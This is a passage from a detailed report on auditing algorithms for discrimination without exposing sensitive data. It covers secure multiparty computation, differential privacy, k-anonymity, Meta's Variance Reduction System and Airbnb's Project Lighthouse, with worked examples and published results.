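Every protocol makes assumptions about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may break the rules in any way to extract data or change the result. In the table of shares above, a malicious lender could report a total of 48 instead of 47, and group A would appear to have three members. Protocols that guard against malicious parties include checks that detect such changes, but they can't detect false data that a party enters at the start.

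Bestavros, Lapets and Varia (2017), in *User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics*, describe two types of party between semi-honest and malicious. Covert parties cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught, and rational parties cheat if they expect to gain more than they would lose from the penalty. A regulated lender is probably closer to one of these than to either extreme, so the threat of an inspection may make a faster, semi-honest protocol good enough.

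Protocols based on shares also depend on the parties not colluding, because anyone who has both 73 and 29 can recover the attribute. If there are only two parties, cryptography cannot stop them from pooling their shares.

### How long does an encrypted audit take?

Kilbertus and colleagues gave an early demonstration with a semi-honest firm and regulator. Each person's sensitive attribute was split into two shares, one for each party, and the firm kept its model secret from the regulator. On five datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, checking a model took between 250 and 827 milliseconds. Training a model to meet the fairness criterion took between 1 and 111 minutes on a laptop. These times exclude preparing the random numbers.

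The check was narrower than a full audit because it limited the covariance between group membership and the model's score instead of calculating an impact ratio. Covariance is easier to compute on shares, but training with this substitute sometimes worked poorly. On the COMPAS data, which had seven sensitive attributes, the models tended to give everyone the same negative prediction. The regulator also received the rest of each person's data in readable form and could have used it to infer the sensitive attributes. Kilbertus and colleagues estimate that hiding this data as well would double the computation required.

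PrivFair is a software library that lets an investigator with test data audit a model that a company wants to keep secret. It runs the model and compares the groups using secret shares, so neither party sees the other's input. Pentyala and colleagues timed it on 200 credit applicants with a simple model and on 56 images with a neural network that recognises emotions.

| Test | Servers | Time if servers are semi-honest | Time if servers may be malicious |
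|---|---|---|---|
| 200 credit applicants | Two | 3.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 200 credit applicants | Three | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| 56 images | Two | 98 minutes | 11.9 hours |
| 56 images | Three | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |

Three servers are faster than two because the software splits each value into three shares and gives each server two of them. Multiplying two values means adding up nine products of shares, and for each product some server already holds both shares, so the servers need to exchange very little. But the parties have to trust that no two servers collude, whereas in the two-server version each party relies only on itself.

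In the slowest test, running the neural network took nearly all of the 11.9 hours, and comparing the groups took less than four minutes. A disparate impact audit usually starts from decisions the firm has already made, so it can skip running the network. Pentyala and colleagues expect running times to grow in proportion to the number of records. At the rate of the credit test, an audit of 100,000 applicants that guards against malicious servers would take about 33 hours on two servers and under an hour on three, either of which would be fast enough for a firm that audits once a quarter.

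### The Boston wage study

The best-known real-world use of secure computation to measure group disparities is a study of pay in Greater Boston. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which the city set up in 2014, wanted employers' payroll figures by gender and ethnicity. Employers worried about confidentiality, and no single organisation would accept liability for the raw data. According to Bestavros and colleagues, even the university originally enlisted to do the study refused to accept it.

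A team at Boston University proposed a simple form of secret sharing, described in *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage*. Each employer adds a huge random number to its pay total for each group, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party sends the university only the sum of all the employers' random numbers, which the university subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals. The university learns what all the employers together pay women, for example, but not what any one of them pays.

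Lapets, Jansen and colleagues reported in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that the 2017 round covered 166,705 employees at 114 employers, about 16% of the area's workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Black women 52 cents and Hispanic women 49 cents. The latest round, in 2025, covered about 125,000 employees at 101 organisations. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows, Research from BU and City* (2026) reports a gender gap of 12 cents on the dollar, down from 21 cents in 2023, and a racial gap of 31 cents, up from 27. Employers volunteer for the study, so some of these shifts may reflect changes in which employers took part.

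Boston's problem was easier than the lender's. Each employer already had the pay and gender of its own staff, and needed to keep secret how much it paid. The calculation required only addition, without matching records or multiplying one party's data by another's. The study shows that organisations and their lawyers will accept secure computation, but it did not have to hide anyone's sensitive attribute from their own employer.

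The researchers spent nearly two years talking to executives, lawyers and human resources staff, and deliberately chose a method simple enough to explain on a whiteboard. They also found that mistakes are hard to fix when nobody can see the inputs. In a related project on spending with minority-owned businesses, one company entered a figure above the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. Lapets and colleagues converted all the shares to a larger range without reading anyone's entry, though they learned that this company's figure was above the limit.

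Massachusetts has since adopted the university's platform for a 2024 law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to report workforce data. Despite the encryption and the legal duty, only 30 to 40% of employers took part in the first collection, according to an estimate by Mayank Varia, who leads the cryptographic work, in Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*.

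### Two teams, two organisations or one chip

Dividing the data between two teams in one company, as LinkedIn does, protects members against a curious engineer or a thief who breaks into one team's storage. It protects them much less against the company itself, because senior managers could order both teams to hand over their files. A court could also demand both files from the company.

Independent organisations have separate managers, systems and legal duties. Bestavros and colleagues suggest contracts that forbid collusion and set penalties for it. A party may also have its own reasons not to look at the other's data. The Boston council, for example, could have exposed itself to lawsuits by obtaining employers' payroll data. The drawback is that personal data still leaves the firm, as shares or in encrypted form, and Article 4a may not allow this in the European Union.

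Secure hardware is an alternative to both arrangements. Some processors can set aside a protected region of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also prove to outsiders which program is running there. The lender and the attribute holder check that proof, send their encrypted files to the region, and receive only the group rates. Because the program works on decrypted data inside the chip, it can divide, compare and run regressions at close to normal speed. But the parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to read protected memory, such as the 2018 Foreshadow attack on Intel processors. Names, groups and outcomes are also briefly together in one place, so a successful attack would expose all three.

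### What could a mathematical discovery break?

The secrecy of additive shares that are kept apart does not depend on any problem being hard to solve. Someone who sees only the lender's 73 cannot tell whether it stands for 0 or 1, and no faster computer or new theorem can change that. But a thief who steals both parties' shares can read everything immediately.

Paillier and elliptic-curve encryption do depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Anyone who could factor n into its two primes could decrypt the lender's outcomes, and anyone who could recover the secret powers on an elliptic curve could test which names are on a list. A large enough quantum computer could do both. Systems based on secret sharing often use such encryption too. In the early Boston rounds, for example, employers protected their random numbers in transit with RSA, which also depends on factoring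 being hard.

In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI gave new reason to worry about such assumptions. They announced in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and they believe the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected because those standards rely on different mathematics.

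The announcement does not show that anyone can read data encrypted with Paillier or elliptic curves, but it does not rule this out, because neither method is part of the post-quantum standards. The main risk for an audit is that someone copies the encrypted files now and decrypts them years later. A person's race will be just as sensitive in twenty years, unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can replace.

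LinkedIn destroys its keys after each session. This stops a thief from finding them later, but not an attacker who can break the encryption without them. Deleting the encrypted files protects against both, as long as nobody has already copied them. NIST's standards can protect shares sent between the parties, but they can't replace Paillier because they cover key exchange and digital signatures, not calculations on encrypted data. Other homomorphic schemes, based on lattices, can compute the same weighted sums and are designed to resist quantum computers.

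### Exact arithmetic on uncertain data

He and colleagues prefer secure computation to adding noise partly because hiring audits often involve few people, and noise can make results from small samples unreliable. But secure computation makes only the arithmetic exact. If the attribute holder infers race from names and addresses, encryption does not correct the errors in those inferences. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the weighted estimator would still give a gap of 7.2 points when the true gap was 20.

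The protection also ends when the parties reveal the result. *A Formal Model for Secure Multiparty Computation* (2023), which uses a pay-gap calculation as an example, notes that the guarantees that apply during the computation do not cover the disclosed output. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022), which was motivated by the Boston study, examines how much an average salary reveals about one contributor, including when the parties repeat the calculation with mostly the same people. In the simplest case, a group has only one member, and its approval rate is the decision on that person's application, however well the parties encrypted it.

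## Can published group statistics reveal individuals, and what does it cost to prevent that?

Encryption hides the inputs to an audit but not its published results, and comparing two results about large groups can reveal information about one person. Suppose a lender reports on Monday that it approved 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 700 of 1,000 in group B. On Tuesday it adds one application, from a Ms Novak. It then reports 501 approvals out of 1,001 for group A and unchanged figures for group B. Anyone who knows hers was the only new application learns that she belongs to group A and was approved.

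Researchers call this a differencing attack. Rounding to whole percentages would hide Ms Novak's effect on group A's rate, which rises only from 50.00% to 50.05%. In a group of ten with five approvals, adding one approved applicant would still raise the rounded rate from 50% to 55%.

### What repeated fairness queries reveal

Some financial institutions keep race and sex from the people who build their models. A compliance team holds the attributes, and the developers ask it for each model's gap in approval rates on a shared test set. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, showed that developers can use the answers to work out who belongs to which group.

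Suppose the test set has 900 White and 100 Black people, and the compliance team reports the White approval rate minus the Black one. A developer submits two ordinary models that agree on everyone except one person, whom only the second approves. From the first model to the second, the reported gap rises by 1/900 if that person is White and falls by 1/100 if that person is Black.

Repeating this for everyone takes about as many queries as there are people, but compressed sensing needs far fewer when one group is small. Each answer gives an equation with one unknown per person. Someone can arrange the equations so that the unknowns are zero for everyone in the majority. Because few unknowns are then nonzero, a few equations are enough to find them, much as weighing random handfuls from a large pile of coins can identify a few counterfeits.

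Hamman and colleagues tested this on a standard dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, using data on White and Black people, 10.4% of whom were Black. They made 40 models by adding small random amounts to one model's scores. The models were about 86% accurate on average, so none would have looked suspicious. The answers for these 40 models revealed the race of all 100 people in the test set, and 400 answers revealed it for 1,000 people. Reporting the size of the gap without its direction still lets a developer sort people into two groups, and the smaller one is usually the minority.

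The attack works only if the attacker gets exact answers, can choose the models, and can see every person's score. A member of the public reading an annual report has neither exact answers nor this level of access. The danger is greater inside a firm, where developers routinely test many versions of a model on the same people.

### Minimum group sizes and k-anonymity

Many organisations withhold figures for groups below a minimum size, such as ten people. This rule would not have protected Ms Novak, whose group had more than 1,000 members, and it can also fail within a single report. If an employer reports 300 applicants, of whom 180 were White, 70 Black and 43 Hispanic, a reader can subtract to find the seven it left out. Osoba and colleagues explain that LinkedIn therefore combines minimum sizes with other controls, including a ban on certain measurements.

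k-anonymity, which Airbnb uses, applies a similar rule to combinations of identifying details. A dataset is k-anonymous if at least k people share every combination of details, such as age and postcode, that an outsider might know. The publisher achieves this by replacing exact values with broader ones, such as an age range. The rule does not help if all k people belong to the same racial group, because a reader then doesn't need to know which row is whose.

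k-anonymity also fails when a reader combines releases. Suppose Ms Novak applied to a bank and an insurer, and each publishes a dataset with k = 3. A neighbour who knows her age and postcode finds three rows in the bank's data that could be hers, for a Black, a Hispanic and an Asian applicant. The insurer used different age ranges, and the three rows that could be hers in its data are for one Black and two White applicants. Black is the only race that appears in both groups, so the neighbour can infer that Ms Novak is Black. Both datasets satisfied k-anonymity, and neither publisher could have known what the other would release.

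### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a reader can learn from a release, whatever else the reader knows. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a person whom the other leaves out. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the person's data as without it. That factor is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which gives very little protection. If the lender publishes only group A's figures with ε = 1, a reader who thought Ms Novak had a 50% chance of belonging to group A can become at most 73% sure that she does. If it also publishes group B's figures with ε = 1, the limit rises to 88%, because moving her from one group to the other changes both sets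 of figures.

The Laplace mechanism provides this guarantee by adding random positive or negative noise to a result. The noise has probability density at x proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The scale b is the result's sensitivity, meaning the most that one person can change it, divided by ε. One person changes a count by at most 1, so b = 1/ε. If the true count is 100 in one dataset and 101 in the other, any published value is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other.

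Suppose an employer hired 100 of the 200 applicants in a group and publishes noisy versions of both counts. Splitting ε = 1 equally gives each count an ε of 0.5 and a scale of 2. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times the scale, or 2.83 here. An error of one hire changes the hiring rate by 1/200, and an error of one applicant changes it by about half as much. The noise in the rate is therefore

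√(2.83² + (0.5 × 2.83)²) / 200 ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. Ordinary sampling error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. The two combine to 3.9 points, so privacy makes the estimate about a tenth less precise.

| Applicants in group (half hired) | Sampling error | Privacy noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 15.8 points | 19.4 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 1.6 points | 3.9 points |
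| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points | 1.1 points |

Privacy noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the group's size, while sampling error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the size. With these settings, privacy noise is larger than sampling error for groups of fewer than about 40 people.

### Randomising each person's answer

The employer in this example still holds everyone's true group. Local differential privacy removes the need to trust the employer by randomising each person's answer before it is collected. In randomised response, the applicant's device reports the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer with probability q = 1 − p. Setting p to e^ε / (1 + e^ε) satisfies ε-local differential privacy. For ε = 1, p is 0.731 and q is 0.269.

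Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority. On average, 146 of them and 2,636 of the other 9,800 will report that they do. The raw count of 2,782 is nearly 14 times too high, but the auditor knows the flip rates and can correct for them. If M people out of n belong to the minority, the expected number of reports is

R = pM + q(n − M),

and solving for M gives

M = (R − qn) / (p − q) = (2,782 − 2,689) / 0.462 ≈ 200.

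Quantification methods use the same correction for a classifier's errors. Here, though, the auditor has set the error rates and knows they are unrelated to whether the lender approved anyone, so the correction doesn't have the hidden bias that BISG can introduce.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. The number of reports has a standard deviation of √(npq), or 44, and dividing by 0.462 gives a standard error of 96 for the minority count. The auditor can say only that the minority has between about 12 and 388 members. The Laplace mechanism would add noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4 to the same count with the same ε. If the lender approved half of each group, the standard error of the minority's approval rate would be roughly 24 percentage points, too large to detect most disparities.

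Finer categories make this worse. With k possible answers, a device reports the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random.

| Question (10,000 applicants, ε = 1) | Chance of reporting the truth | True size of group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the minority or not | 73% | 200 | 96 |
| Which of six racial groups | 35% | 200 | 152 |
| Which of six racial groups, and which sex | 20% | 100 | 209 |

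An audit of this size could measure a group with thousands of members, but not the women in a small minority. It would be most likely to miss people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

### How repeated audits use up the privacy budget

When an organisation publishes several results about the same people, their ε values add up to a total called the privacy budget. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 use a budget of 12, which raises the bound e^ε from about 2.7 to about 163,000. To keep the total at 1, each report could use an ε of only 1/12, and the noise in the hiring rate of the 200 applicants would grow from 1.6 to 19 percentage points. The total grows more slowly under more refined accounting, which allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit.

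This problem affects a developer who tests 40 versions of a model on the same people, but not an employer that reports each month only on that month's applicants, except for people who reapply. Once the developer has used up the privacy budget, the compliance team can refuse further queries or switch to a fresh test set.

Hamman and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by scaling it to the actual group sizes, with an adjustment so that the amount of noise does not itself reveal information. The standard Laplace mechanism has to add enough noise for a dataset in which one group has only two members, where reclassifying one person could shift the gap by about half. For 40 queries about 100 people at ε = 10, they report an average error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the Laplace mechanism. At that setting, the reconstruction attack did no better than guessing against their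 method. At ε = 100, it identified people's race 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These error figures are a poor basis for planning an audit. By the paper's formula, Laplace noise for 40 queries at ε = 10 should have an average size of about 200 percentage points, far more than the reported error. The new method draws its noise from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values and has no finite average size, so an average over a limited number of trials can look too small. The attack does not depend on these figures.

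### Noise in the 2020 census

Noise can also enter an audit through the public data used to infer race. When the US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to its 2020 counts, it kept each state's total population exact but added noise to the racial make-up of neighbourhoods. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found this can cause larger measurement errors for smaller groups.

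BISG multiplies each group's weight by its count in the neighbourhood. If noise turns two Asian residents on a block into four, BISG doubles the odds that an applicant there is Asian, which raises a 40% probability to 57%. Noise can also reduce a small count to zero, which makes BISG rule out that group. An error of two people hardly matters in an area with several hundred Asian residents.

An auditor can therefore reduce the problem by using larger areas, such as census tracts. This should make the disparity estimate only slightly worse, since McCartan and colleagues gained little by using blocks instead of counties. The auditor can also use fully Bayesian BISG, which allows for such errors.

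### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta has used inferred race and noisy counts to measure and correct disparities. In June 2022, the US government alleged that Facebook's algorithms discriminated in choosing who saw housing ads. Under the settlement described in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time. It also stopped using a tool that aimed housing ads at people who resembled other users, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

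The system compares the people eligible to see an ad, based on the advertiser's targeting, with the people who see it. "Variance" here is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of impressions (showings of an ad) in the two audiences. If men account for 50% of the eligible audience's impressions but 40% of an ad's, and women for 50% and 60%, the variance is (10 + 10) / 2 = 10%.

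This measure can miss severe harm to a small group. If Black users account for 10% of the eligible audience's impressions, an ad reaches none of them, and no other group loses share, the race variance is only 10%, which is the threshold Meta had to meet for most ads.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race with BISG, using surnames and ZIP codes. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta, describes how the company collects an ad's impressions in batches. For each batch, software estimates how many impressions went to each racial group, adds noise, updates the ad's running totals and clears the batch. A model then decides whether to raise the advertiser's bid for a particular user, which makes the ad more likely to win the auction and be shown to that user. The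 model receives the noisy measurements and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. The summary must still carry some information about race and sex, or the adjustments could not change who sees the ad.

Adding noise to every batch protects the data as it arrives but makes the totals less precise. If the noise in each batch had a standard deviation of 5, the noise in the total after 100 batches would have a standard deviation of 50, compared with 5 if noise were added only once at the end.

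Meta sets the noise assuming that one change in the data alters a count by at most 1, which is true of a single impression. Someone who sees the same ad 20 times could change the count by 20, so unless Meta limits repeat views, that person's protection is much weaker than the stated ε suggests.

The value of ε is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the privacy protection is or how much error it adds. Imana and colleagues state that Meta did not give the value to the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, either. But Guidehouse notes that a January 2023 agreement on the system's targets defines the privacy settings.

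### Targets, results and outside review

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. The table shows the share of ads with more than 1,000 impressions that stayed within each threshold. The early figures come from Guidehouse's first report, in June 2023, and the later ones from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

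| Measure | First period: target | First period: result | May–August 2024: target | May–August 2024: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex variance at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex variance at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race variance at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race variance at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but both started from Meta's totals. Guidehouse had no individual records from the reporting period, so it tested the method on artificial data.

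Guidehouse found two ways in which privacy noise could make the results look better. First, noise moves some ads across the 10% line in each direction, so the share that passes will rise if more ads lie just above the line than just below it. In 2024, more ads lay just below it. Second, Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which can lower the measured variance of ads with few impressions. Guidehouse considered this replacement reasonable. Meta also left out ads whose audiences were too small for its privacy method, but Guidehouse concluded that these and other omissions were too few to change the outcome. Guidehouse also found the results sensitive to the 50% cutoff Meta uses to assign people to a racial group, but accepted the cutoff as standard practice.

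Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran the same ads with and without a housing label, which switches the system on, and showed them to separate audiences of North Carolina voters. Meta reports the media market where viewers live but not their race, so the researchers included only Black voters from some markets and only White voters from others.

Race variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the label. With the label, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Sex variance was mostly below 5% even without the label. Across all 36 comparisons, the system reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%.

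The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average results of the ads run with the system on. Those ads were therefore bound to look close to the estimate. The test is good evidence that the system makes delivery more uniform, but weaker evidence that it brings delivery closer to the eligible audience's actual make-up.

Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seemed to have much less effect. Black users received 60–65% of impressions for a hair product ad with no label, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they labelled it as a housing ad.

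### Could Meta meet the targets without helping anyone?

The settlement counts impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no sex variance. Meta could also meet the targets by showing an ad less often to the favoured group without showing it more often to anyone else. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) argues that a fair system should prevent this and count the people reached.

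The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could have left most impressions uncorrected and still met its 81% target for race, though the researchers do not show that it did. They also tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less.

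Ebadolahi also objects that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics. Combinations would be difficult to add because the counts are noisy. Measuring Black women separately, for example, would produce smaller counts, which the same amount of noise would distort more.

### After June 2026

The Justice Department says the agreement provided for court oversight through June 27, 2026. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced whether outside review continued after that date or whether the system is still running. The latest Guidehouse report listed on the department's case page is the fifth, from October 2024, but the page dates from January 2025.

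Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, part of its advertising rules, still requires US advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads as a special category, but it does not mention the Variance Reduction System. Advertisers cannot check for themselves, because Meta does not tell them when the system adjusts their bids.

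## Can a third party hold the attributes, and will people provide them?

Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's ad system, received only totals. A third party can also hold the sensitive attributes itself, so that the audited firm never has them. *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposed this for organisations that want to find discrimination in their models without collecting sensitive data. According to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, the third party would store only selected data for audits and could also help firms build fairness constraints into their models. The proposal can work only if both firms and applicants trust the third party and enough applicants are willing to answer its questions.

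### Who could hold the data?

Arrangements vary by country and contract, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Holder | Who usually pays | Can it make the firm supply its decisions? | Who can make it reveal the attributes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Taxpayers, or fees from the firms it supervises | Yes, within its legal powers | Courts |
| Statistics office | Taxpayers | Only for official statistics | Almost nobody, where the law protects survey answers |
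| Research body | Grants, or the audited firm | No | Courts |
| Paid auditor | The audited firm | Only as the contract provides | Courts, and the firm if the contract allows it |
| Court-appointed monitor | Usually the audited firm | Yes, through the court | The court |

A regulator can learn the most, because it can demand the decisions and match them to the attributes. But a firm that volunteers for such an audit may give the regulator evidence against itself, and some applicants will not want to tell a government agency their ethnicity. A statistics office can promise more secrecy. US law, for example, bars the Census Bureau from giving individual census responses to courts or other agencies. Similar rules usually stop statistics offices from publishing results about a named company, so these offices are better suited to studying an industry than to auditing one lender.

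Research bodies and paid auditors see what the firm agrees to show them. In the Boston wage study, the university saw only combined totals. A monitor sees what the court order or settlement specifies, which may be just as little.

If the third party stores readable answers, it can correct mistakes and run new tests, but a thief or a court can obtain everything. If it holds only one of two secret shares of each answer, a court order served on it alone yields meaningless numbers, although a court with power over both parties can demand both shares. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which applicants submit their answers through the third party's service, which then creates the shares. The service therefore briefly handles each answer in readable form. Splitting the answer in the applicant's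 browser would avoid this.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb divides the data differently. Its outside partner sees guests' names and photos but not their bookings, while Airbnb's analysts see bookings and guests' race, but not their names.

Airbnb started the project in 2020 after guests reported that hosts had turned them away because of their race. In a field experiment by Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2016), Airbnb hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively White names. The hosts did not know how these guests identified, so *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) measures perceived race, the race that other people assume a guest to be. If a guest identifies as Latino but hosts take him for White,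 self-reported race would put him in the wrong group for this purpose. Perceived race would suit an audit of a credit model less well, because any disparity there arises through inputs such as income or payment history rather than through someone's perception of the applicant.

The process starts with a table showing, for each guest, how many requests hosts accepted and rejected. Software makes this table k-anonymous, so that every row matches at least k − 1 others. Basu and colleagues illustrate the step with five guests and k = 2.

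| Guest | Before anonymisation | After anonymisation |
|---|---|---|
| Guest 1 | 1 accepted, 1 rejected | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| Guest 2 | 1 accepted, 2 rejected | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| Guest 3 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected | unchanged |
| Guest 4 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected | unchanged |
| Guest 5 | 11 accepted, 1 rejected | row removed |

The software averages the rejections of guests 1 and 2 so that their rows match, and drops guest 5 because nobody else has similar numbers. It then gives each row a random code and creates a second file with the code, first name and profile photo of each guest. It encrypts this file so that only the outside partner can read it, and discards the link between codes and accounts.

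The partner's staff look at each photo and name, then record the race they perceive. Airbnb required people to do this because it thought facial analysis software needed more scrutiny, and because it found in preliminary research that BISG was too inaccurate for this use. The partner returns only the codes and labels. Airbnb joins them to the anonymised bookings, removes the codes and deletes the exchanged files. The remaining tables are deleted automatically after 30 days.

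K-anonymity does not help when all the matching rows have the same label, so Airbnb adds p-sensitivity, which requires at least p different labels among them. If there are too few, the software changes a label at random. Basu and colleagues chose k = 5 and p = 2, and expected fewer than 1% of guests to be in rows that needed this change.

### What the anonymisation costs

Averaging makes groups look more alike. If guest 1 is Black and guest 2 is White, their acceptance rates are 50% and 33% before anonymisation and 40% each afterwards. Basu and colleagues simulated how this affects Airbnb's tests of whether a new feature narrows the gap, with at least 1,000 runs for each of many settings. In one setting, with 400,000 booking requests and a true improvement of one percentage point, the estimated improvement was 3.4% too small at k = 5 and 11.3% too small at k = 100. Across all settings, the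 smallest change a test could reliably detect grew by up to 20%. A larger sample makes small changes easier to detect, but it did not noticeably reduce the underestimation.

Airbnb later replaced these custom simulations with general checks on data quality. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) compares each column before and after anonymisation. Among other conditions, the correlation for numerical columns must be at least 0.90 and the software must keep 99% of rows. These checks don't require anyone's race, so an analyst can find out whether the data are good enough before sending any photos to the partner.

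To test the thresholds, the researchers anonymised synthetic census-style datasets about 400,000 times. When a dataset met all the thresholds, 4.3% of tests for racial differences reached a different conclusion from the same test on the original data, compared with 25.7% when it did not. The researchers also use the thresholds to limit how much data they take. An analyst calculates the sample needed without anonymisation, then tries sizes up to twice as large and picks the smallest that meets the thresholds every time. One real analysis needed 200,000 records. Bloomston's *Project Lighthouse Anonymize* (2026) makes the anonymisation code available to other companies.

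The outside partner is also a weak point. Basu and colleagues considered it highly likely that someone, such as a malicious employee of the partner, would try to match profile photos to public ones and so link a perceived race to a named person. They rated the harm as medium because this would reveal the perceived race of only some guests, in some cases without certainty. They considered it unlikely that a member of Airbnb's own team would change the software to keep the link between codes and accounts, but that change would expose everyone in the dataset. They also assumed that an attacker would get data from only one analysis, so the protection may not hold against someone who collects data from several.

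### Booking success by perceived race

The main published measure is the booking success rate, the share of reservation attempts that end in a confirmed booking. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the rates for US guests.

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
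| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |

The 2021 figures come from a random sample of 750,000 requests. Airbnb originally announced 94.4% for Latino guests, but Fortune (2022) reported 93.4% at the time, which matches the later update.

In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' attempts failed, compared with 5.9% of White guests' attempts. In 2023, the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%. The gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, mostly because failures became less common for everyone. Black guests were still 37% more likely to fail than White guests in 2023, down from 46% in 2021.

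The overall rate can also obscure a larger gap among requests that need a host's approval. Most reservations go through Instant Book, which confirms eligible guests without the host's approval. If Instant Book accounted for 70% of attempts and had no gap, the overall 2.7-point gap would mean a 9-point gap among the remaining requests.

The findings helped Airbnb choose what to change. In 2018 it had stopped showing hosts a guest's photo before they accepted a booking, though hosts could still see first names. The analysis found that this had removed only about a fifth of the Black–White gap. It also found that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews, and having more reviews makes a booking more likely to succeed. Airbnb then made it easier to get reviews, opened Instant Book to more guests and made pending requests more prominent for hosts. Airbnb credits the last two changes with part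 of the improvement, but comparing two years cannot separate their effect from that of other changes in travel or the site.

### Britain's plan for data intermediaries

Few firms could run a programme like Airbnb's, so a shared service is an obvious alternative. In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023) introduced government work on how service providers could responsibly obtain their users' demographic data to test for bias. One option was a demographic data intermediary, an organisation that would collect people's attributes with their permission and make them available for tests by many companies.

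No national intermediary appears to have followed. Such a service is hard to start because companies gain little from it until many of their users have joined, and users have little reason to join before companies take part. If 5% of adults signed up, a lender with 2,000 applicants could expect to match about 100 of them. If the service did succeed, the concern would be that it held the race and religion of millions of people in one place.

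### What makes people willing to answer?

He, Jahangirirad and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed 795 of the responses. They recruited 300 people who were not White because their first sample was mostly White. Participants read an introduction to hiring algorithms and secure computation and had to answer three questions about it correctly. They then made five choices between two hypothetical ways of collecting data for a fairness audit, with the option of rejecting both. Afterwards they ranked the features directly and rated each option.

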